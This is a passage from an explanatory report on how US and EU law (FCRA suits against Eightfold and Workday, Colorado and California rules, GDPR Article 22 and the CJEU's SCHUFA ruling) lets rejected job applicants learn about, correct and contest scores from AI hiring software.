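A company that willfully violates the act owes between $100 and $1,000 in damages even if the applicant can't prove a loss, and may owe punitive damages too. The applicants also sued under a similar California law, which sets minimum damages of $10,000 except in class actions.

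### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through a page whose web address included "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik applied in July 2025 for a job at Microsoft managing a responsible AI program, and received an automated rejection two days later. Both allege they never received a separate disclosure, a copy of any report or a chance to correct one.

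The complaint describes how the software works, based on Eightfold's marketing, a patent and a post by one of its engineers. A language model first compares the job posting with the applicant's profile. The software then calculates more specific features, such as how far her skills overlap with the requirements, what her next job title is likely to be, how closely she resembles people who have done the job well, and how likely she is to join a company of this kind. A final model combines the features into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Eightfold trained this model on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

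Eightfold's privacy policy, as quoted in the complaint, mentions data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and inferences about an applicant's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The two women also allege "upon information and belief" that the company used location data and browsing cookies to evaluate them. The phrase means that they expect to prove the allegation but have not seen the evidence.

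### Is a match score a consumer report?

The act defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, which a business uses to judge whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee, to supply such reports. A "likelihood of success" score that employers buy and use to choose whom to interview fits the definition of a consumer report fairly well. The complaint also says that Congress worried about computers in 1970, and quotes a warning from the debates about people reduced to "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

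Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it makes software that employers build into their own hiring systems, and that the act doesn't apply to software that analyzes information applicants provide themselves. The argument has some merit, since an employer that sorts résumés in a spreadsheet hasn't bought a report from the spreadsheet's maker.

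The answer may depend on what data goes into the score. If the software only compares the clerk's résumé with the posting, Eightfold's description is persuasive. If it adds facts about her from other websites, the result looks much more like a background report. The question is harder if the software uses only her résumé but was trained to score it on millions of other people's careers. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that a company could become a consumer reporting agency just by collecting people's data to train such an algorithm. The complaint relies on this guidance, but the bureau had already withdrawn it in May 2025, so it now carries little weight.

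Courts have also read the act narrowly. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge dismissed a suit over a LinkedIn feature that helped recruiters find people who had once worked alongside an applicant. The judge ruled that these searches were not consumer reports (Mintz, 2015), partly because the act exempts information a company has from its own dealings with the person. National Law Review suggests that Eightfold might use the same exemption. It could cover a résumé that the clerk uploaded to an Eightfold page, but would be harder to apply to data from other websites. The LinkedIn feature also differs from Eightfold's software in that it listed possible references without rating anyone's suitability.

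The case has since moved to federal court, as Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes. As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on Eightfold's motion.

### Disputing an inferred score

Suppose the plaintiffs win, and the clerk's employer uses software of this kind with a cut-off of 3. The software scores her at 2.5. Before rejecting her, the employer has to send her the report, which might contain four kinds of statement:

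| Statement in the report | Example | What a dispute could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | She has four years of payroll experience, when she has seven | She sends proof and the vendor corrects it |
| Inferred skill | She doesn't know how to file payroll taxes, because her résumé omits it | She sends evidence, though the vendor may defend the inference |
| Prediction | She is unlikely to accept a job at a small firm | She can disagree, but neither side can check |
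| Overall score | 2.5 out of 5 | She can show that an input was wrong, but not what the right score is |

The act would help her a great deal with the missing three years, because it would let her see the mistake and require the vendor to fix it. Her corrected file might then score 3.5.

Congress designed the procedure for facts, so it suits predictions poorly. Suppose 80% of past applicants who scored 2.5 would have done badly in the job. The score could summarize that record fairly and still be wrong about the clerk, who may belong to the other 20% but has no document to prove it.

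The act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what a consumer reporting agency must disclose when someone asks for her file. A vendor could cite those words to withhold a match score. However, the employer must separately give her a copy of the report before rejecting her, and if the score is the report, the copy should include it. She wouldn't learn how much each feature counted from either the file or the report.

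The act also sets no exact period for the employer to wait after sending the copy, and doesn't require it to hold the job open during a 30-day investigation. Bhaumik's rejection took two days. The complaint treats a low ranking as a harmful decision in itself, which would require the employer to send the copy before the software ranks the applicant. That is hard to apply, since the copy couldn't include a ranking that doesn't exist yet.

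The procedure could also require employers to send a lot of reports. If 400 people apply and recruiters open only the top 30 files, the employer would owe copies to as many as 370 people before rejecting them. Software could send these automatically, but someone would have to handle the disputes. If the clerk wins her dispute, the vendor must correct the report, but the employer may still prefer someone else, and the act doesn't require it to explain why.

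### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software. He alleges that all of them rejected him. He was already doing one of those jobs as a contractor, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*.

A record like Mobley's can't prove much by itself. Even without discrimination, an applicant with a 3% chance of an offer each time has about a 4.8% chance of getting no offers from 100 applications, so nearly 5,000 out of 100,000 such applicants would have the same record.

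Mobley's surviving claims rest on disparate impact, a doctrine that, like Illinois's 2026 law, covers unintended discriminatory effects. He has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity, which requires data on many other applicants. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that private suits of this kind have become more important since April 2025, when an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority.

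The age claim could also fail on appeal. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in March 2026, HR Dive reports, but federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have agreed with Workday's reading in other cases. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a reversal could come after years of further litigation.

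### Holding the vendor responsible

Discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday never considered hiring Mobley. Lin dismissed his complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed him to revise it. In the revised version, he argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Lin found this plausible because employers had allegedly delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting and advancing candidates, to the software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* attributes much of the result to how automated the software was and how much authority it had.

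This theory matters to the clerk because the same software may have screened her at four employers, and suing each of them would mean four cases about one product. But the theory also gives vendors and employers a shared reason to describe the software's role as minor. An employer in New York City can avoid the notice rule by giving the score slightly less weight, and that lower weight also helps the vendor argue that the employer delegated nothing.

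California law may offer a more direct route. In June 2026 Lin let the plaintiffs proceed under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, under which an agent is liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that an employer broke the law. Lin also held that applicants outside California can use the statute, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. If that ruling stands, an applicant in Ohio could sue any California-based vendor under California law.

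The same ruling allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer, according to HR Dive. Hughes alleges that screening software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or work patterns typical of treatment and recovery. This can happen without an employer asking about her health. Lin decided only that these claims can go forward, and has not found that Workday's software discriminates.

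### Can 15,000 people sue together?

US law lets people with similar age discrimination claims join a "collective action", but each has to opt in. The court decides in two stages whether their situations are similar enough. It first applies a lenient test, and passing it means only that other possible plaintiffs receive notice of the case. After the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to look more closely and break up the group.

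Lin approved the notice in May 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the use of Workday's AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy. Lin reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for everyone in the group, even though their qualifications differ and employers give the recommendations different weight. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to withhold notice. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that in July 2025 she also kept in the group, for the time being, people who applied through HiredScore, a screening product Workday bought in 2024.

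More than 15,000 people joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group, and opposed the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering age, race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the two filings, sets out the company's arguments:

- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any AI feature scored them.
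- The three features at issue came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and each employer chooses whether and how to use them.
- Recruiters decide whom to reject, so the court would have to ask job by job whether an employer had delegated anything.
- The applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

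The variety of features is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because proving that one feature disadvantages older applicants would not prove that a feature built by a different company does too. Judge Lin could divide the plaintiffs by feature, which would be less drastic than making 15,000 people sue individually.

The comparison between employers is less convincing. If an older applicant has a 3% chance of an offer without the software and the software halves it, the chance of rejection rises from 97% to 98.5%. A difference that small could easily go unnoticed in applicants' accounts of their own experiences, even though older applicants would receive half as many offers.

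Workday's figures also suggest that many of the 15,000 did encounter one of the features. About 18% of the employers in the comparison had switched one on, so an applicant who chose ten of those employers at random would have an 87% chance of picking at least one that had. This is only an illustration, because an employer may use a feature for only some jobs. Each person also has to show that she belongs in the group, and this calculation doesn't identify which of her applications the software scored.

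She can't easily show it, because nobody had to give her a record. The HireVue applicants had the same difficulty, and Kistler and Bhaumik had to rely on clues in web addresses. A few saved notices of the kind Illinois proposed in May 2026 would be much better evidence, even if none had helped her when she applied.

### What the plaintiffs can make Workday disclose

After a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand documents and written answers from the other. This process, called discovery, can uncover facts that no notice law has required a vendor to disclose. In written answers that Lin quotes, Workday says its Candidate Skills Match feature uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The feature can also report "pending" or "unable to score", and the last category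 may matter to an applicant whose résumé the software couldn't read.

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests in discovery, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Beeler held that Workday didn't waive the privilege by saying in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias.

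Maatman and his colleagues, whose firm advises companies, recommend that businesses have their lawyers direct bias tests to get the same protection. New York City requires employers to publish an audit, but a vendor can keep a more thorough test private. Part of Beeler's reasoning was that Workday had not given its results to a regulator. That reasoning could discourage vendors from sharing their results voluntarily.

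Beeler also refused to make Workday produce employers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday had a legal right to demand it. Some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out. By November, according to Bot Mutiny, Workday was arguing that the plaintiffs' expert hadn't analyzed age, because the data from discovery contained no ages. The split in knowledge between vendors and employers therefore obstructs both applicants and lawyers with subpoenas.

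The plaintiffs did win one dispute when Beeler ordered Workday to produce records related to its reports to federal agencies on the makeup of its workforce. Because Workday uses its own tools to hire, the records may show whether it knew of any disparities. But records produced in discovery often stay confidential between the parties, so applicants outside the case may learn only what appears in public filings.

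To sue, the plaintiffs have also had to describe years of failed applications in public documents, and Hughes has had to disclose her medical history. Fixed damages and group actions exist partly because few lawyers would sue a company of Workday's size on behalf of one rejected applicant.

The slow pace may be worse. Mobley filed a charge with a federal agency in June 2021 and sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear Workday's latest requests, which concern who may sue together. A trial on whether the software discriminates would come later.

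Other applicants first heard about the case through the notice Lin had authorized. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks, gave March 7, 2026 as the deadline for joining. The group covers applications as far back as September 2020, so some people may have learned more than five years after an employer turned them down that Workday's software could have scored them.

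## Colorado and California: reasons, correction, opt-out and appeal

Few rejected applicants will spend years in court, so a procedure that employers must run could help more of them. Colorado and California have each written such a procedure. Colorado's begins after a rejection and includes corrections and a review by a person. California's requires employers to tell people about the software and, in some cases, let them opt out of it. Employers don't have to follow either until January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 there is no evidence of how they affect applicants.

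### Colorado's first act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI. An applicant rejected with the help of such a system would have received a statement of the principal reasons, including how much the AI contributed. The bill would also have let her correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

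The act never took effect. Technology companies objected to the cost, and some warned that the industry would avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Legislators postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, the trade publication CFO Dive reported. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

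The legislature then replaced the whole act with Senate Bill 26-189, which senators introduced on May 1 and Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official page on the bill, records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The new act leaves out the duty of reasonable care, along with mandatory risk programs and impact assessments, as Davis Polk, a law firm, explains. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps most of the procedure for rejected people but changes the wording:

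| After a rejection | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The principal reasons, and how far the AI contributed | A plain-language description of the decision and the software's role |
| Wrong data | A chance to correct it | Instructions for obtaining and correcting it, though not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

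The change in the last row could matter a good deal. Having someone read a résumé is nearly always technically feasible, but an employer can argue that rereading hundreds of them is not commercially reasonable.

When a review happens, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. For the payroll clerk, this means someone must read her résumé and not just her score. The Illinois and New York City laws on hiring software have no comparable requirement.

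### Putting the reasons back

The 2026 act no longer mentions principal reasons, but the attorney general, Phil Weiser, has to write rules on what rejected people must receive. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore principal reasons. An employer could not cite only its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a principal reason, the employer would have to disclose the score and identify the data behind it. If the software inferred something about an applicant, such as her socioeconomic status from her job history and address, the employer would have to tell her that too.

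This is more useful to an applicant than the statute alone, but its legal basis is weaker. The act directs the attorney general to "clarify and implement" the disclosures, and a business could argue that requiring reasons adds a new duty. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce's response to a revised draft of October 6, similarly objects that several other provisions go beyond the statute.

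The attorney general held a hearing on October 26 and must adopt final rules by January 1. As of early December, no final rules appear to be public. The act sets a start date of January 1, 2027 without requiring the rules to be ready, though Davis Polk describes the start as depending on them. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could still cause a delay. The new act omits the phrase that xAI called vague, which removes one of the company's main objections.

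### A rejection in Denver

Suppose the clerk applies to a company in Denver in early 2027. She has seven years of payroll experience, but the parser finds only four. The software scores her at 66, and the company rejects everyone below 70.

The applicant should have had a chance to see a notice first, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. She doesn't have to live in Colorado, because the act also protects people who live elsewhere if a company evaluates them for an opportunity in the state. The act gives her no right to opt out.

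The company rejects the clerk on March 1 and has until March 31 to send her an explanation. Under the August draft, the explanation would include her score and the principal reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" is specific enough under the draft, so the company could probably write "length of payroll experience". This would puzzle the clerk, who has plenty of payroll experience and wouldn't yet know that the parser had counted only four years.

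To find that out, she has to request her data. According to Crenshaw, the October draft treats a final score or ranking as personal data that an employer must hand over, and allows 45 days for some responses. If that period applies here and she asks on March 31, the answer could arrive on May 15. The company may already have hired someone by then, since the act doesn't require it to hold the job open.

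Once she proves the seven years, she is entitled to have the record corrected. But the company doesn't have to correct the score or run her file through the software again, so her best hope is human review.

Whether she gets a review may depend on how many others ask for one. If recruiters opened only 30 of 400 files and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing a tenth of the other 370 would take about nine hours, and reviewing all of them would take more than 90. The act doesn't set a threshold, but a company could hardly call nine hours unreasonable for a decision about someone's livelihood, though it would have a better case if the reviews took 90.

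The company may also withhold trade secrets from her if it tells her that it has done so, and the vendor may withhold them from the company. The August draft tries to limit this by requiring vendors to supply enough information to satisfy the act without revealing the secret. Fisher Phillips reads the draft to mean that an employer would not be complying if it couldn't explain how its tool influenced a decision. That would give employers a strong reason to demand answers from vendors before renting the software, which no notice rule in Illinois or New York City has done.

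If the company ignores the clerk, she can't sue it under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The company could fix a missing explanation by sending one late. Crenshaw reports that Weiser's office has written that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. For the fiscal year that ends in mid-2027, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee.

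The applicant keeps any right to sue for discrimination, and the act voids contracts that would make an employer or vendor cover the other's liability for discrimination. But if a parser misreads her two-column résumé, that isn't necessarily discrimination.

### When software "materially influences" a decision

The clerk gets none of this unless the software "materially influenced" her rejection, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking her. A tool used only to summarize or organize information for human review is exempt.

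Both drafts of the rules would help her here. If the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, the state would presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer could rebut this, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Seyfarth points out that employers may need to keep evidence of such reviews.

Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers a recruiter who reads the whole file and reaches the same conclusion as the software. That is true, and an accurate tool will trigger the presumption often. But the employer knows how the recruiter reached the decision and the clerk doesn't, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence.

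The Chamber's request to exempt "if-then" rules with criteria set by people is more troubling. Suppose the Denver company had skipped the score and rejected anyone with less than five years of payroll experience. A person would have chosen that rule, and the software would only have applied it. But if the parser had counted only four of the clerk's seven years, the software would still have rejected a qualified applicant by mistake. Correction works best on this kind of error, and the exemption could leave her unable to request it.

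### California's narrower definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency issued California's rules under the state's consumer privacy law. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the rules with Colorado's act. California's rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no size limit and includes nonprofits.

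The software must also replace human judgment, or "substantially replace" it, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The difference from Colorado is large:

| How the employer uses the software | Colorado | California |
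|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 70, with nobody reading the files | Covered | Covered |
| Ranks 400 applicants, and recruiters open the top 30 files | Covered | Probably covered for the other 370 |
| Counts the score for 49% and a recruiter's rating for 51% | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement meets the test |
| Gives recruiters a summary of each résumé, without a score or recommendation | Probably not covered | Depends on what else the recruiter reviews |

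The third row is the hospital that fell outside New York City's notice rule by two percentage points. Colorado's act would probably cover it. California's rules don't apply to the hospital if its recruiter does the job properly, in which case it doesn't have to notify applicants or answer their questions. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wants Colorado to raise its threshold and cites California as the comparison.

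California's approach is defensible because a recruiter who reads the clerk's file carefully may catch the parser's mistake without an appeal. But the clerk can't see whether the recruiter analyzed her file or just confirmed the score. The employer judges which of these happened and doesn't have to tell her.

Business groups pressed for a narrow definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a record of public comments, includes a complaint that the revised rules could still cover routine tools such as hiring platforms. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency dropped that part.

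### Opting out, and the exception for hiring

If the rules apply, an employer must give notice by the time it collects the information it will process. The notice must describe which categories of personal information affect the output, how the employer uses the output, and what role people play. It must also describe the right to opt out and the process for people who opt out. The employer may not retaliate against them.

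This is the only rule in these four American jurisdictions under which an applicant who refuses the software is still considered, so her decision not to opt out would be some evidence that she preferred the software.

Two exceptions remove most of California's right to opt out in hiring. An employer can instead let applicants appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* and National Law Review both describe this second exception. The exception fits the stated purpose of most résumé screeners.

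The word "solely" may limit the exception. Eightfold's software allegedly also estimates how likely a person is to join a company, which is not a measure of ability. An employer that uses such a score probably falls outside the exception and must offer applicants an opt-out or an appeal.

An applicant would find it harder to use the requirement that the software work. The employer is the first to assess whether it does, and Castleman and colleagues found few studies that measured whether screening decisions were valid. A tool could also work well on average and still misread the clerk's résumé.

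If a large company in Los Angeles rejects her automatically and relies on the hiring exception, she can still request information about how the software processed her data, including its output and how the company used it. She will find the error if the answer lists "payroll experience: 4 years", but not if it explains only that the software compared her work history with the posting. California privacy law gives her a general right to correct personal information, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that the automated-decision rules don't mention it. The company could correct her record and leave the rejection in place. She couldn't sue over that, because the privacy law allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches.

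### Civil rights rules and the "No Robo Bosses" bills

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to the tools, require employers to keep the related data for four years, and allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias. Fisher Phillips reads them as strongly encouraging bias audits. They don't entitle applicants to a notice or an explanation, but applicants can sue under the discrimination law, which is also being used against Workday. For example, if a parser drops years of experience because it can't read foreign job titles, rejected immigrants may have a discrimination claim, and the data the employer had to keep would help them prove it.

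California nearly adopted a broader notice rule in 2025. Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required employers to notify job applicants in writing about AI used in employment decisions, according to Ogletree Deakins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad and wrote in his veto letter that it overlapped with the privacy agency's rules. The overlap is only partial for applicants, because those rules don't apply when a recruiter is properly involved.

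Its successor, Senate Bill 947, became law on September 30, 2026, and applies from July 1, 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The employee can also request a description of the data the system mainly used.

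According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), these protections cover decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, not hiring decisions, so the clerk would gain them only after being hired. Legislators also removed a right for workers to sue from the bill, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even this version, citing compliance costs and penalties. In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed the new laws as a breakthrough but said much more remained to be done.

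### Cost, gaming and secrecy

In Colorado, businesses are still trying to narrow the rules. Technology, banking and other industry groups asked for changes at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and complains that the state has published no quantitative estimate of their cost. The October draft would require employers to name each source of personal data and, when someone else holds the relevant data, to list every such party within 15 days. This could be a heavy burden for an employer whose vendor buys from several data brokers, but it should be easy for one that scores only what applicants submit.

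Crenshaw also warns that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. One applicant with one score can't learn much, but a coaching company that collected a thousand scored résumés might discover that adding "payroll tax" raises a score by eight points. That would help honest applicants who had left out a real skill, but it would also help people who lie. This risk is a fair reason to keep the exact weights private, but not to hide the four years from the clerk, because she couldn't use an accurate record of her own career to cheat.

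The Chamber would prefer employers to disclose categories of data instead of final scores. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules, argues for nearly the opposite. Thornhill wants reasons specific to the decision and records of what human reviewers actually considered, because people can't challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The clerk's case supports this, since she can't dispute a category like "work history".

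The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the draft rules a positive step but warned that companies could use parts of them to evade responsibility. Advocates and the Chamber are asking for opposing changes to the rules, which are due within weeks.

Colorado's attorney general must give legislators a first report on enforcement in January 2028. The report will include the number of lawsuits and the number of chances companies received to fix violations. The act doesn't require it to cover how many rejected people asked for a human review, how many got one, or how many decisions changed. Employers must keep records of their compliance for three years, so the attorney general may be able to get those figures by asking for them.

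## European law: consent between unequal parties, explanation and human review

The review procedures in Colorado and California have not started yet, but the European Union has had comparable rules since May 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most uses of personal data, including by employers. Its approach to consent is nearly the opposite of the one in Illinois, where an employer may score a video interview once the applicant agrees.

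### Why an applicant's agreement rarely counts

The GDPR's preamble rules out consent as a legal basis for using personal data "where there is a clear imbalance between the data subject and the controller". The data subject is the person the data describes, here the payroll clerk. The controller is the organization that decides why and how to use the data, usually the employer. The preamble names public authorities in particular, but the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) apply the same reasoning to employment. The board, which brings together national data protection authorities, considers consent a problematic basis for using data about "current or future employees", because few of them can refuse without fearing the consequences.

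The board accepts consent at work only if refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, an employer asks staff whether a film crew may record them in the background, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere. In hiring, the counterpart would be a recruiter who reads the applications of people who decline the software and gives them the same chance as everyone else. The board also presumes that consent isn't free when it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, so consent under the take-it-or-leave-it terms that Illinois permits would generally be invalid.

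National regulators have mostly taken this view. The Greek authority concluded that consent in employment cannot count as freely given, according to JD Supra. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* describes a case in which the Belgian authority did accept consent, from hospital staff who had agreed to let their employer deduct trade union fees. The agreement covered only that purpose, and the hospital gained nothing from it. An employer that screens applicants with software does so for its own benefit, so this decision would give it little support for relying on their consent.

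### What employers rely on instead

This doesn't give the clerk a veto, because consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data, and an employer can rely on another. The Article 29 Working Party, the board's predecessor, discussed the main ones in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work. An employer may use data that it needs for a contract or that the law requires it to use. It may also pursue a "legitimate interest", such as finding a competent payroll clerk, if its method is necessary and proportionate and intrudes as little as possible. Matching a résumé to a job posting could pass this test fairly easily, but searching an applicant's social media would be much harder to defend.

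An applicant's right to object depends on the employer's legal basis for using her data. If the employer relies on legitimate interest, she can object for reasons particular to her situation, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She might object, for example, because the software mishandles her career break. If the employer instead argues that it needs the data to take steps toward a contract at her request, she does not have this right.

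### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR adds a stricter rule for decisions that software makes alone. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right works as a ban, although the wording suggests that people have to claim it. An employer can therefore break the law even if the person being judged never objects or doesn't know about the software.

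The ban has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Explicit consent has the same weakness in hiring as any other consent, so employers are more likely to try the contract exception. European regulators accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one opening may need software to produce a shortlist. The clerk's employer received 400 applications, which recruiters could read in about 33 hours at five minutes each. The employer would have difficulty arguing that reading them all was impossible.

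An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to change the result and to consider all the relevant data, including anything she adds, such as proof of her seven years of payroll experience. Colorado requires a similar review, but only if it is commercially reasonable.

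These safeguards apply only to lawful automated decisions, which leaves an odd gap. If a recruiter was properly involved, Article 22 does not cover the decision, so an applicant whom the recruiter rejects after a careful but mistaken reading of her application has no right under that article to a second opinion. She can still ask for her data and have factual errors corrected under the GDPR's general rules.

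### SCHUFA and the score that decides

If a vendor produces the score and an employer sends the rejection, each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt with a similar arrangement in credit in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

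The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation, since the agency could refuse to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same problem arises in hiring because knowledge is divided between vendors and employers.

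The ruling relied on a finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for academic commentary on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took this finding from the German court that had referred the case. A vendor in another case could dispute the facts.

To apply the ruling to the clerk's score of 66, a court would have to work through four steps:

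1. It would ask whether software evaluated her automatically. A score for how well she suits a payroll job does this, and the GDPR's definition of profiling mentions performance at work.
2. It would ask whether the effect on her was significant. Losing the chance of a job very probably qualifies, because the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.
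3. It would ask whether the employer drew strongly on the score. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below 70 clearly does.
4. If so, the score would be unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied, and she would be entitled to an explanation of it.

The third step is harder in hiring than in credit because employers turn down nearly everyone. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 of them score 70 or more, and recruiters interview 30. If the recruiters ignore the score, they will pass over about 92.5% of the low scorers. "Almost all" low scores would then end in rejection even though the score made no difference. A court would have to compare how often high and low scorers were interviewed. The score determined who had a chance if all 30 interviews went to high scorers, but not if low scorers received 22 or 23 of them, in line with their three-quarters share of the applicants.

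Who controls the scoring also matters. SCHUFA built its scores from its own records and for its own business. A vendor that adds data from other websites, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold does, resembles SCHUFA quite closely. A vendor that only runs software on the employer's files, under the employer's instructions, probably doesn't, and in that case the employer owes the clerk the explanation.

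### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation owed

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so it didn't explain the refusal.

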